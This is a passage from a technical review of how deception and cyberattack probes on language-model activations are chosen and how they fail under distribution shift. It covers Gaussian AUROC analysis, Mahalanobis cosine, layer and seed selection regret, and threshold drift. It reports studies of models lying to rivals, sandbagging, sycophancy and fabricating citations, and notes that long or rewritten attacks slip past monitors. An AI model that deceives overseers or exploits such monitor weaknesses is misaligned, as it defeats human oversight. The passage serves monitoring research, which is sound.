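Suppose the activations of positive and negative examples follow normal distributions with different means but the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Let $\delta$ be the mean of the positives minus the mean of the negatives. Draw one example of each class at random. The positive example's score minus the negative one's is normal with mean $w^\top\delta$ and variance $2w^\top\Sigma w$, since the variances of two independent scores add up. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

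$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{2\,w^\top\Sigma w}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. A probe's AUROC in deployment can change because $\delta$ changes or because $\Sigma$ does.

Take two features with $\Sigma = I$. In validation $\delta = (1,2)$, and in deployment $\delta = (1,-1)$.

| Probe weights | AUROC in validation | AUROC in deployment |
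|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 0.943 | 0.376 |
| (1, 0) | 0.760 | 0.760 |

For the probe (1, 2), $w^\top\delta$ is $1 + 4 = 5$ in validation and $1 - 2 = -1$ in deployment, and the denominator is $\sqrt{10}$ in both cases. This probe scores best on validation data, and choosing it results in a regret of 0.384.

The ranking can flip without the second feature changing sign. If $\delta = (1,t)$ in deployment, the probe (1, 2) stays ahead as long as $t$ is above 0.618, so the second feature can lose about two thirds of its strength before the ranking flips. Below $t = -0.5$, the probe does worse than chance. A change in $\Sigma$ alone can also flip the ranking. If $\delta$ stays at $(1,2)$ but the variance of the second feature rises from 1 to 25, the probe (1, 2) drops to 0.638 while the probe (1, 0) stays at 0.760.

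In this model, the log-odds of a positive label are a constant plus $\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}x$, so changing $\delta$ changes the relation between activations and label. Methods that assume covariate shift, such as tuning on pseudo-labels, don't protect against this change because they assume that relation stays fixed.

### When the validation labels fit two properties

The second feature could be anything that accompanies the label in the validation data. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a case where it matches the label perfectly. A system prompt gives a language model a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore always equal with allies and always opposite with rivals. Fitting a probe to either label on ally data produces the same probe, and on rival data that probe's AUROC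 for the truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one.

In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals on every evaluated trial after reinforcement learning. At the final layer, probes fitted on ally trials had an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit on rival trials, while probes fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second set of probes had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from separating the true bit from the model's answer. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probes may have detected a retained copy of it.

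In another experiment, which resembles a selection problem, Jayabahu used 15 system prompts to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. For one of these prompts, a probe fitted on ally trials under that prompt and a probe fitted under a reference prompt both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the first probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. A developer with only ally data would have no reason to prefer either probe, and choosing the first would lower AUROC on the rival trials by 0.906.

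### Directions with high and low variance

Under the Gaussian model, the Fisher discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, has the highest AUROC of any direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that no nonlinear score does better either. When features are uncorrelated, the Fisher discriminant divides each feature's mean difference by that feature's variance, so a small but consistent difference can get a very large weight. The main alternative is the mean difference $\delta$, which ignores the variances.

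Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances 1 and 0.01, and their class means differ by $\delta = (1, 0.2)$ in validation. The Fisher weights are (1, 20) and the mean-difference weights are (1, 0.2). In deployment, one of the two differences disappears.

| Probe | Validation | Only the high-variance difference remains | Only the low-variance difference remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher discriminant | 0.943 | 0.624 | 0.897 |
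| Mean difference | 0.769 | 0.760 | 0.511 |

Validation prefers the Fisher probe by a wide margin, and whether that is right depends on which difference survives.

This bears on the choice of penalty because, as Alpman and Altun (2026) point out in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, a logistic probe on balanced, centred data approaches the mean difference as its penalty grows. They studied a change of language model, training probes on one model and transferring them to another with a rotation fitted on 600 unlabelled sentences. A parameter $\gamma$ moves the probe from nearly the Fisher discriminant at $\gamma = 0.001$ to the mean difference at $\gamma = 1$. The table gives AUROCs on the truthfulness benchmark TruthfulQA across 12 ordered pairs of models.

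| $\gamma$ | Same model | Other model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.853 | 0.602 |
| 0.1 | 0.904 | 0.645 |
| 0.5 | 0.929 | 0.739 |
| 0.9 | 0.931 | 0.813 |
| 1 | 0.873 | 0.824 |

Selecting $\gamma$ on the original model would give 0.9, with a regret of 0.011. But if the only candidates were 0.1 and 1, the same rule would give 0.1, with a regret of 0.179. Logistic probes with a cross-validated penalty also transferred worse than the mean difference on three of four tasks. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts, they scored 0.91, while the mean difference scored 0.97.

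Alpman and Altun found that low-variance directions correspond less well between models, and that probe weights on these directions are unstable even within one model. When they fitted two probes on separate halves of the training data, the cosine between the probes was below 0.2 at $\gamma = 0.3$, but between 0.78 and 0.97 at $\gamma = 1$. More training data did not fix transfer to other models. On TruthfulQA with $\gamma = 0.1$, larger training sets raised AUROC on the original model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it on other models from 0.72 to 0.62.

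Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) favour the opposite remedy. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, they argue that a penalised probe relies too much on high-variance directions. If the probe's weights are expressed for directions rescaled to variance 1, its penalty on a weight $v_k$ is proportional to $v_k^2/\lambda_k$, where $\lambda_k$ is the direction's original variance. A direction with 100 times the variance therefore receives a hundredth of the penalty for the same $v_k$. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling and decorrelating the activations before fitting.

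In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, a spurious feature had five times the scale of the useful one and agreed with the label on 90% of training examples but only half of the test examples. Whitening gave nearly perfect test accuracy when there were fewer noise features than training examples, and still helped a lot when there were more. It also improved robustness on standard benchmarks of spurious correlation. But whitening can inflate directions that contain mostly noise, so the researchers first shrink the estimated covariance.

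The two results fit the last two columns of the invented example. Whitening helps if the spurious signal has high variance, and the mean difference helps if the low-variance signal fails to carry over to deployment. The evidence for deception probes is mixed. In *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), the mean difference was generally the weakest of the structured probes. I.i.d. validation data can't show which method will work better in deployment, because both signals predict the label in that data.

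### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

The AUROC formula can also be written as a comparison between the chosen probe and the best probe for deployment. For two probes with weights $a$ and $b$ and a covariance matrix $M$ of the deployment activations, the Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\cos_M(a,b) = \frac{a^\top M b}{\sqrt{(a^\top M a)(b^\top M b)}} .$$

With $M = I$ this is the ordinary cosine. Now let $\delta$ and $\Sigma$ describe the deployment data, let $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$ be the Fisher discriminant there, and let $z = \sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$ measure how far apart the classes are. Since $\Sigma w^* = \delta$, putting $M = \Sigma$ gives

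$$\mathrm{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z\,\cos_\Sigma(w,w^*)}{\sqrt2}\right).$$

In the two-probe example $z = \sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi$ of the cosine. The cosine with the best deployment direction, (1, −1), is −0.316 for the probe (1, 2) and 0.707 for the probe (1, 0), so their AUROCs are 0.376 and 0.760, as before.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use the covariance of all the deployment activations, with both classes pooled together. With balanced classes this is $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$. The cosine then has a plain meaning, as the correlation between the two probes' scores on deployment data. Writing $s = w^\top\delta/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$ for the probe's signal-to-noise ratio, they prove that

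$$\cos_{\Sigma_{\text{tot}}}(w,w^*) = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}} ,$$

which approaches $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ when the classes are far apart. The AUROC, $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, is also an S-shaped function of $s$, and the two curves bend in nearly the same way. Plotted against each other, they give almost a straight line:

| Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.79 |
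| 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.998 |

The ordinary cosine between two probes can be low even when they agree, because it includes differences in directions where the activations hardly vary. Suppose two probes both put a weight of 1 on a feature with variance 1, and independent random weights of about 0.1 on each of 1,000 other features with variance 0.0001. Their ordinary cosine is around 0.09, but their Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.999, and they rank the examples almost identically.

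### Tests on truthfulness and other concepts

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) first reported the near-linear relation in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, before there was a proof. Their main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B and ten datasets. Five contain true and false definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. Three come from earlier work on deception and cover role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The team built the other two. In the sycophancy data, the model gives up its original answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the "expectation-inverted" data, the prompt asks for dishonest statements, so a true statement counts as the lie.

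Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one type of factual statement worked well on the other four. For instance, a probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored about 0.28 on the ordinary statements, as one would expect if it had partly learned the reversed label. A developer who validated on several types of factual statement would have seen excellent transfer and still had a poor detector of sycophantic lies.

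A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists, but training on a single domain doesn't find it. The geometry also depends on the language model's training. Probes trained on factual statements reached 0.74 on sycophancy in the base versions of two Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Across pairs of training and test datasets, a linear fit of AUROC on the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the data, which has fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. In five kinds of simulated data, including heavy-tailed ones, the Mahalanobis cosine had an $R^2$ of at least 0.957, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.012.

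Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte repeated the test with two more models and 24 datasets from three areas. They split each deployment dataset in half, estimated the covariance and the reference probe on one half, and measured AUROC on the other.

| Model and datasets | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender classification | 0.976 | 0.723 |
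| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The measure's fit depends on how the covariance and the reference probe are chosen. On the truthfulness data, replacing the total covariance with the within-class covariance lowered $R^2$ from 0.98 to 0.83, because the relation is then S-shaped. Using the mean difference as the reference probe lowered it to 0.79. On the general language tasks, keeping only the variance of each activation and ignoring the correlations between activations gave an $R^2$ of 0.002.

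The theory also requires classes that are far apart. The estimates of $z$ were above 20 for every dataset, but they are probably much too high, because several datasets have far fewer examples than activation dimensions. An AUROC of 0.95 on held-out data corresponds to a $z$ of only 2.3.

Class balance is a more practical concern for monitoring. With balanced, well-separated classes, a probe with an AUROC of 0.95 has a cosine of about 0.76. If only 1% of deployment examples are positive, the same formula gives a cosine of about 0.23 at that AUROC. The candidates' order on one deployment distribution stays the same, but 0.23 would alarm someone used to balanced data.

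### A diagnosis that needs deployment labels

Estimating $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ requires only unlabelled deployment inputs, but estimating $w^*$ requires labels. A developer who has those labels can measure each candidate's deployment AUROC directly, or train a new probe on them. The Mahalanobis cosine therefore explains why a probe failed but is not enough on its own to select one. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest removing the need for labels by finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method, but they leave this to future work.

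Unlabelled deployment inputs do allow a weaker check, which is to measure the correlation between two candidates' scores. If the scores are almost perfectly correlated, choosing between the candidates hardly matters. If the scores are uncorrelated, the candidates cannot both have a correlation above 0.71 with the best direction, so under the Gaussian model with balanced classes, at least one of them has an AUROC of 0.92 or less. The correlation doesn't show which one, and two candidates that agree may both be wrong.

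All the candidates may also perform poorly in deployment. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), truthfulness probes on the model Tülu-3-8B had validation AUROCs from 0.58 to 0.95, depending on the layer. On fabricated citations, none of the probes at 33 layers exceeded 0.528, and the main one scored 0.434. A probe trained on citations scored 0.453 higher, while choosing the best truthfulness probe would have gained less than 0.1.

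### Selecting principal components

If a probe fails because it relies on the wrong directions, removing those directions before training might help. In the two-probe example, dropping the second feature raises the deployment AUROC from 0.376 to 0.760. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, by Yoo and Skapars, tests this idea on Llama-3.1-8B.

The source data are role-play scenarios in which the model has a chance to lie. After removing ambiguous responses, Yoo and Skapars had 172 deceptive and 59 honest ones. They used three target datasets. In Insider Trading Report, the model acts as a trader and decides whether to admit using inside information. In Insider Trading Confirm, it has already hidden this and has to confirm its story. In Sandbagging, it follows instructions to underperform on some tasks.

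They standardised the source activations, computed their principal components (uncorrelated directions ordered by variance), and kept the first 100. The table compares probes trained on the source data using the full activations with probes trained on each target dataset using only these 100 components.

| Target | Source-trained AUROC | Target-trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.936 |
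| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The 100 components evidently contain enough information to detect deception in each target. The source-trained probes combine it badly.

Yoo and Skapars ran a greedy search to see whether source data could produce a better probe. The search starts with no components, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the target AUROC of a probe trained on the source data, and stops when no component adds more than 0.001. It kept an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging. AUROC on held-out target examples rose from 0.706 to 0.929 for Insider Trading Report and from 0.606 to 0.832 for Sandbagging, close to the scores of probes trained on target data. Taking the same number of components in order of variance worked as well only on Insider Trading Confirm, the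 easiest target.

The search chose components by their performance on labelled target examples, so a developer without deployment labels could not run it. The search does show that a good subset of components exists.

Two simpler rules did not find such a subset. Ranking the components by weight in the source-trained probe transferred about as well as using all the activations. Ranking them by weight in a target-trained probe worked fairly well on Insider Trading Report but fell below chance on Sandbagging, even though this rule also uses target labels.

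The AUROC formula suggests a reason. Component $k$ adds $w_k\delta_k$ to the separation between the classes, where $w_k$ comes from the source data and $\delta_k$ from the target, so it helps only if the two have the same sign. Selecting components by the size of their source weights or their target weights doesn't check whether the signs match. If a component has large weights of opposite sign in the two datasets, both rules will select it and it will lower the AUROC. The greedy search avoids such components because it tests the source-trained weights on the target.

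Ten of the 15 components that the source probe weighted most heavily were among the first 12. When the search ran on all the Insider Trading Report data, eight of the 13 components it chose came after the fiftieth. This pattern fits Holstege and colleagues' concern about high-variance directions, but it does not mean that the deception signal occupies only a few components. *Beyond Liars' Bench* found that removing linear directions one after another weakened deception probes without uniformly destroying the signal, which suggests that the representation is partly distributed.

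In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found a shared subspace in a different way, by looking for attention heads (small components of a language model's layers) that respond strongly to both sycophancy and factual falsehood. Mean-difference probes on this subspace transferred with an AUROC of 0.83 on a Gemma model. This is far better than the 0.55 for sycophancy in Llama-3.3-70B, though the models and datasets differ. Finding the shared heads also required examples of both tasks.

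Yoo and Skapars tried one selection method that uses no target data. For each of the 100 components, they gave the language model GPT-5-mini the eight source examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest. GPT-5-mini described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6. They ran the rating twice and kept the 19 components that scored 6 both times.

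A probe trained on these 19 components reached an AUROC of 0.881 on Insider Trading Report, closing 78% of the gap between the ordinary source-trained probe and the greedy search. On Sandbagging it reached 0.662, closing 25% of the gap. Insider Trading Confirm was uninformative because nearly every method did well. Insider Trading Report has so few deceptive responses that its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03, but the gain there is still well outside the noise. The gain of 0.056 on Sandbagging is less certain.

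The components' descriptions give some idea of how the method works, but a plausible description is an imperfect guide to what transfers. One component, which scored 6, contrasts denying or deflecting with giving details, a distinction that could apply in many settings. Another, which scored 3, contrasts talk of medical leave with talk of project status, yet the greedy search selected it for both Insider Trading Report and Sandbagging. These results all come from one layer of one model and one source dataset.

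## What selection on mismatched data has cost probes

Measuring selection regret requires deployment results for both the chosen candidate and the best one. Kramár and colleagues report both for ten designs of their cyberattack probe, using test data in place of deployment data.

### The validation data for the Gemini probes

The table shows where they used each kind of prompt. No prompt appears in more than one of the three sets.

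| Kind of prompt | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, harmless, ordinary | yes | yes | yes |
| Short, harmless, about cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
| Multi-turn, harmless, about cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
| Long, harmless | no | no | yes |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | yes | no | yes |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes |
| Attacks rewritten to evade safeguards | no | no | yes |

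Each kind of prompt has its own error rate, which counts false alarms for harmless prompts and misses for attacks. Kramár and colleagues set the threshold to minimise a weighted average of these rates on the validation data. False alarms on ordinary prompts have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on harmless cybersecurity prompts 2. Only two kinds of prompt appear in validation, so the loss there reduces to

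$$\frac{50\times\text{false-alarm rate} + 5\times\text{miss rate}}{55} .$$

An increase of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate counts as much as an increase of ten points in the missed-attack rate. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, this weighting treats one missed attack as about as bad as 100 false alarms. The test loss uses the same weights.

### Choosing among 100 seeds

Choosing the seed with the lowest validation loss out of 100 for each design, instead of the seed with the median validation loss, lowered test loss by an average of 0.008 and a median of 0.003 across designs. The choice of design affected test loss much more. With median seeds, the mean linear probe had a test loss of 0.064 and the best design had 0.025, or 0.027 according to the paper's table of seeds.

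The next table shows four of the designs. The first two score every token with a linear function. One averages the scores over the prompt, and the other takes the highest value of a moving average. The attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. The rolling attention probe computes such weighted averages in windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. Kramár and colleagues selected this last design for their further experiments.

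| Design | Test loss, median seed | Test loss, chosen seed | Test loss, best seed | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 0.064 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.001 |
| Linear, moving average | 0.084 | 0.086 | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| Attention | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.018 | 0.017 |
| Rolling attention | 0.027 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.004 |

Across all ten designs, the chosen seed's test loss averaged 0.014 above the best seed's. Selecting on validation data achieved about a third of the improvement over the median seed that a perfect choice would have brought. The true gap between the chosen and best seeds is probably smaller, because the lowest of 100 test losses is partly due to luck. Some of the gap may also come from the thresholds, which depend on the validation data too. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a better mix of validation data might narrow it.

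Part of the gap between designs may come from training. On public datasets without a distribution shift, the mean linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, while Kantamneni and colleagues' ordinary logistic regression had 0.944. Kramár and colleagues attribute the difference to training settings they had tuned for much larger probes. A well-trained linear probe might therefore also have done better in the cyberattack tests.

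### What validation without long prompts could not reveal

The long test prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, most of them code. In the long attacks, the harmful request comes before, after or between the pieces of code.

| Design | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
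| Rolling attention | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

On short attacks, the miss rates differ by about five points. On long attacks, they range from 0% to 99%.

The mean linear probe fails on long prompts because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose 200 tokens of an attack each score 10 and all other tokens score −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 1.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −0.998, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the maximum instead makes false positives more likely as prompts get longer, because more tokens can score high by chance.

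Validating only on short prompts would have favoured the wrong probe. On the short ordinary prompts and short attacks in the test data, the attention probe has a loss of 1.2% under the validation formula, and the rolling attention probe has a loss of 1.4%. A developer who saw only those figures would have picked the attention probe, which misses 88% of long attacks, over the rolling attention probe, which misses 3%. More short prompts would not have helped. The attention probe was also at or near the top on the public datasets, where training and test data came from the same distribution.

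Validating on long prompts would have exposed the problem without any change to the training data. Training on long prompts also worked, giving an attention probe a test loss of 0.024, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

Kramár and colleagues generated about 2,500 of their probe designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. They disclose in an appendix that the score included errors on long prompts, so those designs' success on long prompts is weaker evidence that short validation data are enough. They also picked the rolling attention probe after seeing test results, which biases its test loss slightly downward. This choice probably made little difference, since the three leading designs were statistically indistinguishable.

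Even with the right prompts, the ranking of probes depends on how the loss weights each type of error. An earlier version of the work gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that weighting, the attention probe had a slightly lower test loss than the final AlphaEvolve design (0.94% against 0.96%), even though it missed 92% of long attacks and the AlphaEvolve design missed 30%.

### One probe for ten kinds of deception

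For the 2,000 deception probes of Natarajan and colleagues, deployment could mean several different things. In their sweep, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions had mattered most, so they fixed the other settings and compared wordings. Some instruction pairs each targeted one of 16 types of deception, such as concealment or bluffing, and others varied only the phrasing. The ten test datasets include role-play, sandbagging and five sets from MASK, a benchmark that gives a language model reasons to lie.

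| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC on the ten datasets |
|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen on validation data | 0.721 |
| Best type-specific probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 |

The single chosen probe gained 0.032 over the standard instructions, and choosing separately for each dataset gained 0.108. The difference of 0.076 mixes a mistake in selection with a limit of using one probe. Write $A_{jd}$ for the AUROC of probe $j$ on dataset $d$, $\bar A_j$ for its mean over the datasets, and $\hat\jmath$ for the chosen probe. Then

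$$\operatorname{mean}_d \max_j A_{jd} - \bar A_{\hat\jmath} = \big[\max_j \bar A_j - \bar A_{\hat\jmath}\big] + \big[\operatorname{mean}_d\max_j A_{jd} - \max_j\bar A_j\big].$$

The first bracket is the selection regret, and the second is the shortfall that would remain even with the best single probe. In an invented example, probe P scores 0.9 and 0.5 on two datasets, and probe Q scores 0.6 and 0.7. Choosing the best probe for each dataset gives a mean of 0.80, while P alone gives 0.70 and Q alone gives 0.65. A developer who picks Q therefore falls 0.15 short of 0.80. Of that, 0.05 is regret from not picking P, and the other 0.10 would remain even with P.

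The published averages are not enough to calculate the two brackets separately, but they do put an upper limit on the first. No single type-specific probe can average more than 0.797, so a better choice among those probes would have raised the average by at most 0.076.

The validation data make some regret likely. Natarajan and colleagues used 25 honest and 25 deceptive examples from each of three of the ten datasets. On one of these, Convincing Game, the standard probe already scored 0.984 and the best type-specific probe 0.985, so it could hardly distinguish between candidates. None of the three datasets with the largest possible gains was in the validation data:

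- MASK known facts, where AUROC could rise from 0.374 to 0.697
- MASK doubling down, from 0.565 to 0.727
- sandbagging, from 0.518 to 0.657

These three account for 58% of the total gain from choosing afterwards.

There is also evidence that any single probe's performance is limited. Instructions about giving the convenient answer under pressure worked best on MASK known facts, while instructions about concealment worked best on sandbagging. Probes for different types of deception also ranked responses differently, and their scores fell into several clusters.

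The figure of 0.797 is too high, however, because the probes were chosen and scored on the same data. MASK known facts has about 200 responses, so an AUROC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.036. If 16 probes were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 0.06 too high. The real probes' scores are correlated, so the inflation is smaller.

A split-half test shows that the differences are not all noise. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best type-specific probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first in 45% of cases, compared with 6% by chance, and in the top three in 67%. Its AUROC on the second half would be fairer to compare with 0.797.

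Knowing the type of deception in advance also helps, though not reliably. On artificial test sets for the 16 types, the probe for the matching type beat the standard one on 12 and ranked in the top three on 8.

All these gains are small compared with the effect of suitable training data. On nine of the ten test datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset reached at least 0.993 on the rest. These probes may have learned peculiarities of each dataset, but the gap suggests that better candidate probes would help more than better selection among the existing ones.

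### Choosing a layer on the training distribution

Many developers choose a probe's layer by cross-validation on the training data. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, did this for all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, keeping each matched pair of examples in the same fold. They took the earliest layer with the highest AUROC. For deception, the AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20 and exactly 1.000 at layers 12 and 13, so they chose layer 12. They had almost no reason in this data to prefer layer 12 to layer 20, although the two could differ a great deal in deployment.

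Harder validation data can reveal differences between layers that don't show up on easy data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) compares layers of two older language models, GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. On easy data, AUROC was close to 1 at every layer. On mixed data, the best layer beat the last one by 0.9 to 6.0 percentage points of AUROC, and the best layer was layer 1 or 2 in five of eight cases.

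Bajwa and Poesio also compared five probes at each chosen layer, combining two ways of fitting a direction with several ways of pooling tokens. The table shows what a developer would have lost by picking the probe with the highest AUROC on held-out data from the training distribution. For deception, the shifted data are other deception scenarios; for high-stakes situations, they are real conversations instead of synthetic prompts; and for sycophancy, they are arithmetic instead of factual claims.

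| Behaviour | Winner on the training distribution | AUROC there | AUROC on shifted data | Best AUROC on shifted data | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Three probes tied | 1.000 | 0.679 to 0.722 | 0.722 | 0 to 0.043 |
| High stakes | Logistic, attention | 0.996 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.019 |
| Sycophancy | Mean difference, last token | 0.976 | 0.879 | 0.879 | 0 |

AUROC fell by about 0.1 to 0.3, but the regret was at most 0.043. Validation scores were therefore a good guide for choosing among these five probes, even though they greatly overestimated performance. These results don't measure the regret from choosing a layer, because all five probes for a behaviour used the same layer.

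In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a general validation procedure picked layers 4 and 5 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B for two deception probes from earlier work. The probes were close to chance on most tests at those layers, so the main results use layers 22 and 36, chosen with role-play data.

Each probe scored higher at its later layer than at its early layer on some tests and lower on others. Over five tests, the first probe scored between 0.47 and 0.65 at layer 4 (average 0.54) and between 0.17 and 0.86 at layer 22 (average 0.52). The second probe ranged from 0.29 to 0.51 at layer 5 and from 0.00 to 0.96 at layer 36. A score near zero means that the probe separates the classes but has the sign reversed. Which layer has the lower regret depends on which of the tests deployment resembles.

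Validating on new scenarios makes the test more realistic, but those scenarios may yield too few positive examples. *PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) used probes to choose a layer at which to intervene against harmful tool calls. It kept related scenarios together and chose the layer on 16 scenarios used for nothing else. These produced 2,560 responses per language model, but for one Qwen model only two were positive, both from the same family of scenarios. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on positives and negatives, so misclassifying one of those two responses lowered it by 25 points.

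Wiryadi also chose layer, pooling and penalty on the training distribution, then tested the probes on types of software vulnerability absent from training. For 147 vulnerabilities, each fixed by changing one function, the five probes scored the vulnerable version above the fixed one 61% to 67% of the time. On the training distribution, the Qwen2.5-Coder 7B probe had the highest held-out AUROC, 0.846, and the Devstral-Small probe the lowest, 0.771. On the new types, Devstral-Small was best at 66.9% and Qwen2.5-Coder 7B was second to last at 61.2%. Each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the apparent regret of 5.7 points from choosing the Qwen probe could be chance.

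### Choosing a layer on the evaluation data

Some papers report the highest test score across all layers. This makes the test regret zero by construction, but it inflates the reported score. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measures this inflation for models of brain recordings across 36 combinations of benchmark, model and initialisation. Choosing the layer on validation data instead lowered the reported score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191.

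The inflation also affected conclusions about where a model holds information. In 9 of the 36 combinations, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's final output when the layer was selected on test data, but was more than 0.01 worse than the final output when the layer was selected on validation data. In 11 others, the intermediate layer still beat the final output when selected on validation data.

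The effect can be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) compares 12 layers per language model and, for each test fold, chooses the layer with the best accuracy on the other two folds. The highest score over all layers exceeded the score from this fairer method by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

Choosing the settings for a main result after seeing a sweep can distort a comparison even if the sweep is fair. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) chooses layers on two random seeds and scores them on a third, but discloses that it picked the fixed setting for its main analysis after looking at the sweep. At one such fixed setting, a probe located an artificial change in a language model's activations 83.1% of the time, while the model's own answers were right 37.7% of the time. At the setting selected for the answers in the sweep, they were right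 89.6% of the time.

Selecting by a cross-domain average falls between these practices. Yoo and Skapars took their layer from an earlier cross-domain comparison, and Natarajan and colleagues chose their single probe by its average on three datasets. An average favours candidates that transfer widely. It also inflates the score for every domain it includes, unless the developer keeps the examples used for selection out of the evaluation, as Natarajan and colleagues did. Even then, scores on those domains no longer measure how the probe performs on an unfamiliar kind of deception. Leaving out one scenario at a time avoids this problem, because each probe is tested on a scenario that is new to it.

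### A threshold can fail while the ranking holds

A probe can keep its AUROC and its rank among the candidates in deployment while its alarms become useless. Suppose its scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for attacks, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. This gives an AUROC of 0.983. On validation data, a threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of harmless prompts and detects 75% of attacks. If a new style of prompt in deployment then raises every score by the same amount, the AUROC stays at 0.983, but the threshold flags more harmless prompts.

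Precision is the share of alarms that come from real attacks. If $\pi$ is the share of prompts that are attacks,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\times\text{detection rate}}{\pi\times\text{detection rate} + (1-\pi)\times\text{false-alarm rate}} .$$

| Rise in all scores | AUROC | False alarms | Attacks detected | Precision, half attacks | Precision, 1 attack in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 98.7% | 7.0% |
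| 0.5 | 0.983 | 3.4% | 88% | 96.3% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 91.2% | 1.0% |

In a million prompts with 1,000 attacks, the threshold at first produces about 10,000 false alarms and 750 correct ones. If all scores rise by 1, it produces about 92,000 false alarms and 950 correct ones. A test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts would barely show the problem. If only the scores of harmless prompts rise by 1, false alarms increase just as much, detection stays at 75%, and the AUROC falls to 0.921.

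When attacks are this rare, a developer can correct the false-alarm rate without labels by setting the threshold to flag the top 1% of recent deployment scores. False alarms then cannot be much above 1% of harmless prompts. But this doesn't show how many attacks the probe still detects.

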